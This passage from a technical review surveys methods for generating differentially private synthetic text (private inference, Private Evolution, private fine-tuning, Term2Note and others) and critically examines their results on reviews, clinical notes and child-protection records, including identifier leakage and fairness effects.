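An earlier method added Gaussian noise to the probability of every token and picked the token with the highest result. Amin and colleagues calculate that, at comparable privacy, even a model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 at every step would have less than a 1% chance of writing 30 tokens without an error. The noise would often raise one of the 256,000 wrong tokens above the correct one. Methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten texts at reasonable values of ε.

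Private inference protects the records from people who read the output, but not from whoever runs the model. It also needs the model's scores, which companies rarely provide in full. OpenAI used to return probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens and later cut this to five, according to Amin and colleagues. In practice, a hospital would run an open model itself. If a patient has several notes, they must all go into the same prompt, or the patient's ε will be higher than stated.

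### Why every token costs something

Each new token uses the real records again, so the privacy losses add up. For $r$ tokens from one batch, Amin and colleagues prove that

$$\rho = \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With the settings above and δ = 10⁻⁶, generating one synthetic text of 200 tokens from a batch gives ε ≈ 1.5, and generating 25 from the same batch gives about 8.4. Each patient is in only one batch, so texts generated from other batches don't increase that patient's ε.

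Solving the first equation for $r$ and multiplying by the number of batches, $n/s$, gives the total number of tokens that $n$ records can yield:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{2\rho\, n\, s\, \tau^2}{c^2}$$

Larger batches therefore yield more text, but each token takes $s$ runs of the model. At ε = 10, 1,000 records in batches of 250 yield about 6,800 tokens at a temperature of 1, or 34 texts of 200 tokens. Ponomareva and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb of about 25 such texts. Amin and colleagues got a much higher yield per record on Yelp, making 200,000 synthetic reviews from 560,000 real ones at ε = 10. Shorter texts and higher temperatures also raise the count, but higher temperatures make the text less coherent.

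### Tokens that cost nothing

Many tokens, such as the "of" in "shortness of breath", are easy to predict without private records. Amin and colleagues therefore add a public prompt, which contains no real record, and compare the prediction from it with the average prediction from the private prompts. If the two are close, the program draws the token from the public prediction. The program also adds noise to the comparison, and uses up privacy budget only when the predictions differ too much.

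This helps most with records in a fixed format, where as few as 20% of the tokens have to come from the private prompts. In one test, Amin and colleagues imitated 27,412 film records, each with six fields such as title, year and cast. At ε = 1, private inference alone produced 94 records, 74% of them in the right format. Adding the public prompt raised this to 893 records, 93% of them in the right format.

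The second figure comes from a very permissive comparison. On a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 2 (no overlap), the program accepted the public prediction up to a distance of about 1.5. It could therefore generate text without using the private records even when three quarters of the probability lay on different tokens. The format check doesn't measure whether the synthetic films resemble the real ones.

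Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, use the public prediction for every token. Instead of clipping a private prompt's scores $z_i$, they clip only the difference between these and the public scores $z_{\text{pub}}$:

$$\bar z = z_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \mathrm{clip}_c(z_i - z_{\text{pub}})$$

The public scores capture most of the grammar and vocabulary the model has learned, so the differences are small. On patient notes, a limit of $c \approx 1$ left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, whereas clipping the full scores required $c \approx 8$. Since the privacy loss depends on $c/s$, the batch can be eight times smaller. Vinod and colleagues report reductions at least this large on medical, legal and commercial text. Their method can generate long private texts with less than about eight times the compute of ordinary generation.

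A small $c$ also limits how much the records can change the model's output. With $c = 1$ and a temperature of 1, the odds between two tokens can change by a factor of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, even if every record in the batch favors the same token. An abbreviation that only one hospital uses might start out thousands of times less likely than the usual term, and would then stay rare in the synthetic notes.

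### How good is the text from private inference?

Amin and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to sort real news articles into four topics, using their synthetic articles as examples. With 64 synthetic examples made at ε = 1, GPT-3 sorted 78.7% of the articles correctly, compared with 75.3% with four real examples and 84.7% with 64 real ones.

Private fine-tuning did better when the aim was to train a separate classifier on a large synthetic dataset. Amin and colleagues say that a gap remains between private inference and the best fine-tuning method, though private inference matched or beat fine-tuning all the weights in some tests. Their generator for private inference had 2 billion weights and the fine-tuned one had 8 billion, so the gap may partly reflect model size.

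Private inference did better than private fine-tuning when there were few records. *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) reports a test with only about 1,000 news articles. GPT-3 classified 80.1% of real articles correctly when its examples came from private inference and 68.1% when they came from private fine-tuning at the same ε. A fine-tuned model has to learn from all the noisy updates before it can write one good article. Private inference leaves the model unchanged, so having fewer records only reduces how much it can write.

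The synthetic texts may still match the whole collection poorly. Ponomareva and colleagues cite later work that found low MAUVE scores for text from private inference. If a batch contains complaints about heating, potholes and noise, the average prediction fits none of them well. Putting similar records in the same batch improved the match.

### Letting the records vote

Private Evolution keeps the real records out of the prompts. A language model generates candidate texts, and the real records affect only which candidates are kept. Researchers first developed the method for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text.

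The language model first generates many varied candidate texts from a zero-shot prompt. A separate, smaller model turns each candidate and each real record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each real record counts as a vote for the candidate with the nearest embedding. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts and prompts the language model to rewrite them. The kept candidates and their rewrites become the candidates for the next round.

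Suppose 200 real heating requests vote on four candidates, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the program keeps two.

| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heat since yesterday and we have a baby | 92 | −6 | 86 | kept |
| Radiator is leaking onto the floor | 61 | +9 | 70 | kept |
| Hot water stops every morning | 47 | −12 | 35 | dropped |
| Please thank the crew who fixed our boiler | 0 | +14 | 14 | dropped |

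The tenant's complaint is one of the 92 votes for the first candidate. Without it the count would be 91, a difference the noise easily hides. The language model might next rewrite the first candidate as "No heat for three days and my mother is ill", which could win votes from people with a sick relative at home.

One vote can change one count by 1, so each round has μ = 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Over $T$ rounds, μ grows to $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. Ten rounds with σ = 10 give μ ≈ 0.32, or ε ≈ 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. μ doesn't depend on the length of the texts, so a 500-word synthetic note has the same privacy guarantee as a 20-word one.

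The language model receives only texts that it generated. A hospital can compute the embeddings on its own machines and use any commercial model to generate the texts without sending it any notes.

Xie and colleagues had to change the original procedure to make it work for text. The original selected candidates at random in proportion to their votes, which filled the dataset with duplicates. They instead kept the candidates with the most votes, made several rewrites of each, and included both the kept candidates and the rewrites in the next vote. With GPT-2 generating the text and no noise added, these changes raised the accuracy of a classifier for Yelp star ratings from 44.9% to 67.5%.

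Votes become scarce when the synthetic dataset is large. If a hospital with 8,000 records wants to keep 2,000 texts out of 14,000 candidates, each candidate gets about 0.6 votes on average. Ten rounds at ε = 1 require noise of about 12 votes per candidate, so only candidates that attract dozens of votes reliably stand out. This may be why Ponomareva and colleagues recommend making no more synthetic texts than there are real records. If the noise outweighs the votes, the selected texts will be roughly what a zero-shot prompt would have produced, fluent but with little relation to the hospital.

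### Private Evolution against private fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, 8,396 peer reviews of machine-learning papers and 75,316 medical abstracts. Each method produced 5,000 synthetic texts for the Yelp dataset and 2,000 for each of the others. For reviews, the table shows how often a classifier trained on the synthetic text classified real reviews correctly. For abstracts, it shows how often a small language model predicted the next word correctly. The last column shows results without private records, and the other columns show results at ε = 1.

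| Task | Fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (%) | Private Evolution, GPT-2 Large (%) | Private Evolution, GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-3.5, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: star rating | 68.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 62.3 |
| Yelp: type of business | 74.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Peer reviews: research area | 38.6 | 38.1 | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| Peer reviews: recommendation | 32.1 | 32.0 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| Medical abstracts: next word | 31.1 | 27.2 | 32.4 | 31.9 |

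When fine-tuning and Private Evolution both used GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning was clearly better on medical abstracts and about equal elsewhere. GPT-2 had probably learned little medicine in pretraining, and Private Evolution can only choose among texts the model can generate. With GPT-3.5, Private Evolution did better than fine-tuning on both the peer reviews and the abstracts.

On the abstracts, GPT-3.5 already beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 without any private records, scoring 31.9% in the zero-shot column. The votes added only half a point there, but they raised accuracy on the research area of peer reviews from 34.4% to 41.9%. For the recommendation, the fine-tuned GPT-2 did no better than a classifier that always gives the most common answer, which scores 32%.

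Fixing the number of synthetic texts also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, since a fine-tuned model can generate as many as the user wants. Fine-tuning methods have since improved. On medical abstracts, text from Tan and colleagues' small topic-guided model was more useful at ε = 1 than text from Private Evolution with GPT-3.5 at ε = 4.

Private Evolution needed far less computing than private fine-tuning. To produce 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large, Xie and colleagues spent 1,764 GPU hours on private fine-tuning and 7 on generating the reviews. Private Evolution took 27 GPU hours with one rewrite of each surviving review and 139 with six.

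However, writing its prompts requires some knowledge of the records. For Yelp reviews, Xie and colleagues told the model the type of business and suggested subcategories such as steakhouses. People can guess what a restaurant review contains, but Ponomareva and colleagues ask how someone could write a good prompt for sensitive records that nobody is allowed to read.

### Methods that mix the two ideas

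Nagesh and colleagues use private statistics to write the prompts. Their method, DP-KPS, starts from a public list of 400,000 medical terms and uses noisy counts to pick 1,000 that are common in the hospital's notes. It then draws sets of ten terms that resemble the notes, again with noise, and prompts a language model to write a medical record containing them. The model receives only the noisy selection, so the privacy guarantee also covers the generated records.

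They tested this on 16,000 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC, half of them from patients with heart conditions. A classifier trained on the synthetic records recognised heart patients with 71.6% accuracy at ε = 6 and 72.2% at ε = 15. Training on a similar number of real summaries gave 76.0%, and guessing would give 50%.

Private Evolution did worse in this test when the prompts did not mention heart disease. It stayed at about 50% with the same number of prompts, but with ten times as many it reached 63.8% at ε = 6 and 72.3% at ε = 15. Xie and colleagues had put the class in the prompt, which is safe only if the classes are public.

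A list of terms gives little information about how they are related, so the model has to invent the connections. In a test on encyclopedia summaries, one list included "1929", "1944", "musician" and "duo". The model wrote about a duo that formed in 1944 and released its first album in 1929.

Ma and Rajtmajer's method stays much closer to the originals. It takes a sample of real posts, masks obvious identifiers and has a summarising model write several shorter versions of each. It then picks one version using a noisy selection, and a language model expands that version into a full post and rephrases the result. Finally, filters remove texts that are too similar to the originals or too easy for a model to predict.

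The ε in this method covers only the noisy choice. All the versions of a post are summaries of it, so even a random choice among them reveals what the post was about. The published output for the homeless family, from a run without noise, mentions a sister, twins, a daughter with autism and a month of unpaid rent. Adding noise to the choice would not have removed these details from the other summaries. One of the filters also compares the output with the real posts without adding noise. An ε of 1 here is therefore not comparable with an ε of 1 for Private Evolution or private fine-tuning.

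The results fit this reading. At ε = 1, the method adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 to similarity scores between 0 and 1, which makes the choice almost random. Yet the noise did not lower next-word accuracy, which was 32.5% at ε = 1 and 29.6% at ε = 4 when Microsoft's Phi-4 generated the text. Private Evolution scored higher at both settings, with 34.5% at ε = 1 and 34.6% at ε = 4, even though its privacy guarantee covers the whole process.

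Ma and Rajtmajer also report that membership inference attacks did little better than chance on their data. But their filter for predictable texts removes the ones that one of these attacks would be most likely to flag as members. Without the filter, that attack separated members from non-members perfectly when GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts.

Their method beat private fine-tuning, 35.5% to 5.1%, with GPT-2 at ε = 1. The fine-tuned model wrote mostly incoherent text. The dataset had 8,948 posts, which is few for private fine-tuning, and poor settings may have made its result worse.

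### Which method suits which records?

Ponomareva and colleagues' survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, compares the three main families.

| | Private fine-tuning | Private inference | Private Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 records | not recommended | not recommended | preferred |
| More than 10,000 records | preferred | not recommended | not recommended |
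| ε of about 10 | preferred | not recommended | not recommended |
| ε below 1 | not recommended | not recommended | preferred |
| Access to the model | weights | scores for each token | generated text only |
| Amount of output | unlimited | about 25 texts of 200 tokens per 1,000 records at ε = 10 | up to the number of real records |
| Length of each text | no privacy cost per token | short, because every token costs privacy | no privacy cost per token |
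| Records unlike public text | copes well | copes moderately | copes badly |
| Wait for the first text | long | short | medium |

Even the methods whose privacy loss does not grow with each generated token have mostly produced texts of a few hundred tokens, so a hospital that wants ten-page case histories has little evidence of how well these methods would work.

The thresholds are rules of thumb. The survey's table doesn't cover collections of 5,000 to 10,000 records, and a summary elsewhere in the survey still has the placeholder "XX K" for the amount needed for fine-tuning. The collection of 8,396 peer reviews falls in that range, and on it Private Evolution with GPT-3.5 did better than a fine-tuned GPT-2.

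The advice against private inference for small collections looks too strict. In Bie and Syed's test with 1,000 articles, private inference did better than fine-tuning, although they did not compare it with Private Evolution. Ponomareva and colleagues do recommend it for quick prototypes, because it produces the first texts within minutes and a developer can compare them with the batch they came from.

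Most of the survey's authors work at Google, whose researchers developed several of the fine-tuning and inference methods, while Private Evolution came largely from Microsoft. The survey's preference for fine-tuning on large collections is still consistent with Xie and colleagues' own Yelp results, where fine-tuning did slightly better. An owner can also combine the two approaches. With a total of ε = 10, the survey suggests using 9 for fine-tuning and 1 for a vote that picks the most realistic of the generated texts.

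The records' similarity to public text may matter as much as their number. Private Evolution can draw out a style or topic that the language model can already produce, but it has no direct way to supply a fact that the model lacks. The method therefore suits restaurant reviews better than a hospital ward's internal shorthand.

### The case for prompting

The best argument for private prompting is that outsiders cannot privately fine-tune the strongest commercial models. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, but Xie and colleagues found none that offered DP-SGD. A hospital must therefore choose between a weaker model trained on its notes and a stronger one guided only by votes based on those notes.

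Prompting a stronger model can produce more useful synthetic text than fine-tuning a weaker one. Xie and colleagues used synthetic medical abstracts made at ε = 1 to train models of several sizes. The smallest, with 4.4 million weights, predicted real abstracts about equally well after training on text from the fine-tuned GPT-2 (23.1%) or from GPT-3.5 with Private Evolution (22.9%). Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 52.0% with the GPT-2 text and 56.4% with the GPT-3.5 text. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of well-written text. If so, tests with small classifiers underestimate the benefit of generating text with a stronger model.

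Private Evolution also suits an owner who cannot keep the records for long. A support centre could embed each ticket as it arrives, count its vote and then delete it, whereas private fine-tuning needs the whole collection at once.

These comparisons used GPT-2, released in 2019, as the fine-tuned model. A hospital can now privately fine-tune an open model with several billion weights, which writes far better than GPT-2. Commercial models have also improved greatly since GPT-3.5, so we can't tell from the old scores which approach would do better with current models.

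## How useful are the results on patient records and other high-stakes text?

Most of the scores so far come from restaurant reviews, news and medical abstracts, which are short, public and fairly easy to classify. Fewer studies have tested private training on hospital notes or social workers' case files, and their results are considerably worse. There is very little evidence outside medicine. According to *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), the closest earlier release of synthetic human-services data contained only structured records, with no free text.

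### Why clinical text is hard

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 122,202 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. The notes average about 3,360 tokens, while the synthetic Yelp reviews averaged fewer than 90. Clipping caps the gradient of each record as a whole, so each token of a discharge note has far less influence on the weights than each token of a review.

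The average note contains 203 medical terms. More than half of the notes include at least one term that appears in no other note, and in sections such as medication, over 96% of notes have a unique combination of terms. A privately trained model can write such terms only if it learned them in pretraining.

Diagnoses are just as unevenly spread. Hospitals label each stay with codes from the ICD, an international list of diagnoses used for billing and statistics. MIMIC-III, the earlier version of the database, uses more than 5,000 codes, but the studies below test only the 3 to 50 most common. Hospital datasets are also small by the standards of private training. MIMIC-III covers just over 40,000 patients, and one of the studies below had only 1,304 notes.

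### From three diagnoses to ten

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, Ramesh, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used MIMIC-III hospital notes and 3.1 million notes from a county's child protective services. The county's notes still contained real names. They privately fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Each hospital note was prefixed with diagnosis codes, and each county note with an administrative label such as "investigation" or "call screen". They then trained classifiers on the model's synthetic notes and tested them on real ones.

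The table shows F1 scores. For the hospital notes, it shows macro-F1, which averages the scores of the individual codes, so less common codes count as much as common ones.

| Training data for the classifier | 3 codes | 5 codes | 10 codes | Child protection, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 90 | 75 | 67 | 86 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 87 | 73 | 61 | 80 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 85 | 60 | 40 | 69 |
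| Synthetic, ε = 4 | | | | 65 |
| Few-shot prompting, no privacy | | | 47 | |

Private synthetic notes look almost as good as real ones with three codes, but with ten they lose 27 points, 21 of them because of privacy. The customer-feedback experiment also did worst on the attribute with the most classes, though most of that loss came before any privacy was added. On the child-protection notes, privacy at ε = 8 lowered the score by 11 points, even though there were only five labels. Ramesh and colleagues think the generator often misses the link between label and text in these notes because it is subtle.

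The last row comes from a 7-billion-parameter medical model that had real notes in its prompt and no privacy protection. It did better than the private model but worse than the much smaller model fine-tuned without privacy, although it also wrote fewer notes than that model.

A classifier can often succeed by spotting a few keywords, so Ramesh and colleagues added a test that needs coherent text. In coreference resolution, a program must identify which phrases refer to the same person or thing, such as "the patient", "he" and "Mr. Smith". They used an existing program to label the synthetic notes, trained a second program on those labels and tested it on real notes labelled by people. For hospital notes, the second program's F1 score was 55 after training on real notes labelled in the same way, 44 on non-private synthetic notes and 44 on private ones. Adding privacy therefore had almost no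 effect on the score, while replacing real text with generated text lowered it by about 11 points. The score of 55 varied by about 13 points between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Training on text from the few-shot prompt gave a score of 59, probably because a larger model writes more coherently.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

A hospital can train a program to suggest diagnosis codes either privately on real notes or on private synthetic notes. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared these options with a third, distillation, using 44,778 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and the 50 most common codes. Every method produced a classifier with 1 billion weights.

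For the synthetic option, a privately trained generator with 3 billion weights wrote 44,778 notes from lists of codes, and the classifier was trained on those notes. For distillation, ε was split equally between a generator and a teacher, a second model of the same size that learned to assign codes. The teacher scored every synthetic note for all 50 codes, and the small classifier learned to reproduce those scores. The small classifier was trained without real notes, so this last step is post-processing.

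The table gives micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all codes, so common codes dominate it.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training | 25.8 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| Synthetic notes | 22.0 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Distillation | 21.7 | 28.9 | 33.0 |

Direct training scored higher than distillation at ε = 2, where each of the two large models used in distillation had a privacy budget of only ε = 1. Distillation scored higher at ε = 4 and ε = 6. Distillation took 38 to 49 hours of computing, compared with 5 to 10 for direct training. Training on real notes without differential privacy scored 52.1.

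None of the private scores is good. The average note has 4.5 codes, and the paper gives the frequency of the five most common codes. Based on these figures, assigning those five codes to every patient, regardless of the note, would score about 28. Training on the synthetic notes never reached that score, and direct training clearly passed it only at ε = 6. However, the private classifiers did learn something about the other 45 codes, which this rule would never assign.

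Dufour and Duncan conclude that distillation is the most practical method, but their figures suggest that the gain comes from the size of the teacher. With a total budget of ε = 6, the teacher used ε = 3 and scored 32.1, more than the small classifier scored when trained directly with the full budget. They did not train a 3-billion-weight classifier with all of ε = 6, which might well have beaten every method in the table. They prefer the small model because it runs 2.7 times as fast on about half the memory.

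They attribute the poor results of synthetic notes to a lack of clinical detail, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled classifier also learned from synthetic notes, written by a generator with half the privacy budget, and scored 33.0. The main difference was the source of the labels. In the synthetic option, each note kept the codes from its prompt, even though the generator had probably often written a note that didn't fit them. A hospital that wants to share labelled synthetic notes may therefore get better results if it uses part of its privacy budget to train a private classifier to relabel them.

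The study has other limits. It cut every note to 512 tokens, about 17% of the average length, even though the discharge diagnoses usually come near the end of a note. It ran each method only once. It also included no non-private synthetic notes for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the private notes' shortfall comes from the noise. The flat scores from ε = 2 to ε = 6 suggest that other problems matter more than the noise.

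An earlier study of direct training, *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?* (Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger drop. It trained two medical language models on 8,066 hospital admissions, again with 50 codes. At a reported ε of 9.97, micro-F1 fell from 73.6 to 27.2 for one model and from 67.3 to 30.8 for the other. Part of the drop is probably due to the small batches of 32 notes and the low learning rate, a combination that did badly in Li and colleagues' experiments. The stated noise multiplier of 0.05 also doesn't match the reported ε, because under the usual definition it would give a vastly larger ε.

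### Building a note from medical terms

Wu and colleagues try to make long notes easier to generate by separating what a note says from how doctors write it. Their method, Term2Note, works as follows:

1. Software splits each real note into up to six sections, such as history, examination and medication, and lists the medical terms in each.
2. A model with 1 billion weights trains privately on most of the notes. It learns to write each section from its terms and the sections before it.
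3. For notes set aside from this training, the program turns each section's terms into an embedding, adds noise, and has a second model turn the result back into a list of terms. The second model has trained only on terms from other, public notes.
4. The first model writes several new notes from each noisy list, and the program keeps the one that a medical language model finds most predictable.

The term step splits its ε across the six sections of a note, so at ε = 8 each section gets about 1.3. The writing step has a separate budget. Because the two steps use different notes, the overall ε per note is the larger of the two budgets, not their sum. However, the guarantee applies to each note rather than each patient, so a patient with one note in each step could have an ε of 16.

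The resulting notes look far more like real ones than those from older methods. At ε = 8, their MAUVE score was 0.37, compared with 0.02 for ordinary private fine-tuning and 0.01 for Private Evolution. Term2Note without privacy scored 0.46. Most of the improvement comes from writing one section at a time. With noise-free terms, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.02 when Wu and colleagues generated whole notes at once.

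Three physicians compared 412 pairs of notes and clearly preferred Term2Note's to those from Private Evolution. Two physicians then each checked 20 notes generated at ε = 5 for errors. One found no clinical problems in 45% of the notes. Errors in the rest included conflicting medications and omeprazole, a stomach drug, being described as an antibiotic.

Wu and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on these notes perform about as well as those trained on real ones, but the evidence is weak. The task was to assign 20 broad groups of diagnoses using only 204 notes, split into about 163 for training and 41 for testing in each round.

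| Training data | Micro-F1 | Macro AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| Term2Note, no privacy | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Term2Note, ε = 8 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Term2Note, ε = 5 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Term2Note, ε = 2 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

The private notes score higher than the non-private ones on micro-F1, which suggests that the test is too small to rank them. The last column is the AUC averaged over the groups of diagnoses, where guessing scores 50. By this measure, the classifiers trained on synthetic notes could barely tell patients with a diagnosis from patients without it. They may have reached a decent micro-F1 mostly by learning which groups are common.

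In a larger test, Wu and colleagues trained a model on more than 36,000 notes to write the summary of a patient's hospital stay from the rest of the note. Its single-word overlap with the real summaries scored 27.3 after training on real notes, 13.1 with non-private synthetic notes and 15.7 with synthetic notes at ε = 8. Training on synthetic notes instead of real ones therefore cut the score by about half. Privacy noise was not the reason, since the score fell at least as much without it.

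### Shorter texts with more errors

Private training also changes the language that models produce. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights, both without privacy and at ε = 1, 5 and 10. Their three collections, each with 6,000 to about 14,000 training texts, were verbal autopsies (interviews in which someone who knew a dead person describes the final illness), Reddit posts about mental health, and book summaries.

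The table shows the average length in tokens for the three models that the paper discusses in detail.

| Collection | Real texts | Synthetic, no privacy | Synthetic, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal autopsies | 180 | 184–203 | 31–105 |
| Mental-health posts | 142 | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Book summaries | 495 | 410–516 | 164–196 |

At ε = 1, the private synthetic texts were 43% to 83% shorter than the non-private ones. The abstract gives the reduction as "at least 77%", but 77% is how much longer the non-private texts were than the private ones, at the low end of the range.

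Grammar and vocabulary declined less. Çano and Habernal scored grammar by counting errors per token, where a score of 1 means no errors. For the autopsies, real texts scored 0.69, non-private synthetic texts scored 0.60 to 0.68, and synthetic texts at ε = 1 scored 0.52 to 0.60. The share of two-word phrases that were not repeats fell by 10% to 29% across the three collections.

These effects would probably be weaker with more data and better settings. The batches contained only 8 or 16 texts, which is very few for DP-SGD. With 1.9 million Yelp reviews and ε = 4, private training shortened the text by only about 5%.

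Çano and Habernal then trained classifiers on the synthetic texts and tested them on real ones. For the autopsies, the classes were 44 causes of death.

| Training data for the classifier | Cause of death (accuracy, %) | Book genre (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 89 | 47 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 87–88 | 31–40 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | 84–87 | 9–10 |

Losing a few points at ε = 1 would be an excellent result on a task that required medical knowledge, but this one doesn't. More than 95% of the interviews name the cause of death, so a classifier can look for the word "malaria" without learning which symptoms point to it. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the synthetic interviews describe symptoms correctly. Book summaries almost never name their genre, and the private texts were nearly useless for classifying them into 227 genres.

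Some of the accuracy a model loses in private fine-tuning is lost because of the fine-tuning itself. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model answered 57% of a set of clinical knowledge questions correctly before fine-tuning on a medical corpus, 27% after ordinary fine-tuning and 22% after private fine-tuning. Comparing only the first and last figures would make the whole loss look like an effect of the privacy protection.

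### Names that reappear

Yue and colleagues found none of their planted details in synthetic reviews at ε = 4. Ramesh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on hospital and child-protection notes and got unstable results. A name planted ten times in the hospital notes ranked 5,986th out of 10,000 candidates without private training and 3,378th with it, as if private training had made the name easier to guess. So Ramesh and colleagues also searched the synthetic notes for identifiers that were already in the real notes.

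Ramesh and colleagues counted the distinct phrases of one to four words that surrounded an identifier in both the real and the synthetic notes. For the hospital notes, the count was 16,271 without privacy, 10,312 at ε = 8 and 8,934 at ε = 4. For the child protection notes, the corresponding counts were 4,970, 1,555 and 1,434. They conclude that a substantial risk of leakage remains.

These counts don't mean that the guarantee failed, because a guarantee per note does not cover strings that many notes share. The identifiers in the MIMIC notes are placeholders left by de-identification, such as "Hospital1 18", and one placeholder can appear in many notes. In the county's notes, many people share a first name. The study also has no count from a model that had never seen the notes, for comparison. But ε = 8 per note gives practically no protection to a family with dozens of notes that all use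 the same names.

Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, searched for leaked identifiers at several values of ε. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 clinical notes with realistic substitutes for the patients' details. To generate each synthetic note, they gave the model key phrases from one real note, with identifiers such as names and dates removed. The table shows how many of the 1,304 real notes had an identifier reappear in their synthetic version, and what share of the key phrases the synthetic notes included.

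| | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights: notes affected | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights: notes affected | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large: notes affected | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1: key phrases included (%) | 21.9 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2: key phrases included (%) | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 Large: key phrases included (%) | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 24.1 |

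For Llama 3.1, neither leakage nor quality depended much on ε, probably because private training on so few notes, in batches of eight, hardly changed the model, which could already write a note from key phrases. GPT-2 had to learn this from the real notes. It did so when trained without differential privacy, but it also leaked the most. Private training reduced both its leakage and its usefulness.

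The ε in this study covers only the training. Each prompt reuses a real note, so the synthetic notes do not have a guarantee of ε = 1 or even ε = 8. In one published example, the real patient worked at Alaska Air, the prompt contained "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". In another, the patient was a Mr. Martin, and the model signed the letter "Martin Easterling, M.D." This may be a coincidence, because the doctor's surname was in the prompt and Martin is a common first name. When Sarkar and colleagues left the identifiers in the prompts, the number of affected notes rose to between 257 and 323 for the two Llama models. They are right that private fine-tuning alone does not make notes meet the Safe Harbor standard, but for the Llama models the prompts were probably a larger source of leaks than the training.

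### Why small groups lose most

Clipping and noise both do more harm to patients with unusual records. Suppose a batch has 95 records from a large group, each with a gradient of length 1, and 5 from a small group that the model predicts badly, each with a gradient of length 10. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, the small group supplies 50 of the total length of 145, or 34%. With $C = 1$, clipping leaves the large group's gradients unchanged and cuts the small group's to a total of 5, which is 5% of the new total. Ordinary training partly makes up for a group's small size because the model's errors on that group produce long gradients, but clipping removes this correction.

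The noise then hides patterns that few records share. Let $m$ be the number of records with a certain pattern, and let $a$ be the share of each clipped gradient's length that teaches the model this pattern. Over $T$ steps, the pattern's total contribution is about $m a q T C$, while the noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma C \sqrt{T}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

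$$\frac{m\, a\, q \sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

For the hospital with 50,000 notes, $q = 0.02$, $T = 1000$ and σ = 1. We assume that $a = 0.01$ because each detail is a small part of a long note. A pattern found in half of the notes then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 158. A pattern in 158 notes has a ratio of 1, so the noise is as strong as the signal. A drug reaction in 10 notes has a ratio of 0.06, and the model will learn essentially nothing about it from these records.

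Experiments largely agree. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a large study in which clipping and noise disproportionately harmed underrepresented groups. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) traced which patients' records most influenced a model's predictions of death in hospital. According to Dadsetan and colleagues, the most influential records for predictions about Black patients were those of Black patients in ordinary training, but those of white patients in private training.

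Studies of text find similar effects, with some contradictions. Ramesh and colleagues measured how far each ethnic group's rate of missed diagnosis codes differed from the overall rate and added up the differences. The total was 0.35 for classifiers trained on real notes, 0.39 with non-private synthetic notes and 0.53 with private ones at ε = 8. Few-shot prompting, which adds no noise, gave 0.49, so poor synthetic data can widen the gap by itself. The same measure for men and women stayed between 0.02 and 0.04.

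Dadsetan and colleagues trained directly on real notes and found the reverse. The gap between men and women in the share of correct codes found rose from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points for one model and from 0 to 3.4 for the other. The effect on ethnic groups depended on the model. Group size is unlikely to explain the gap between men and women, since neither group is small.

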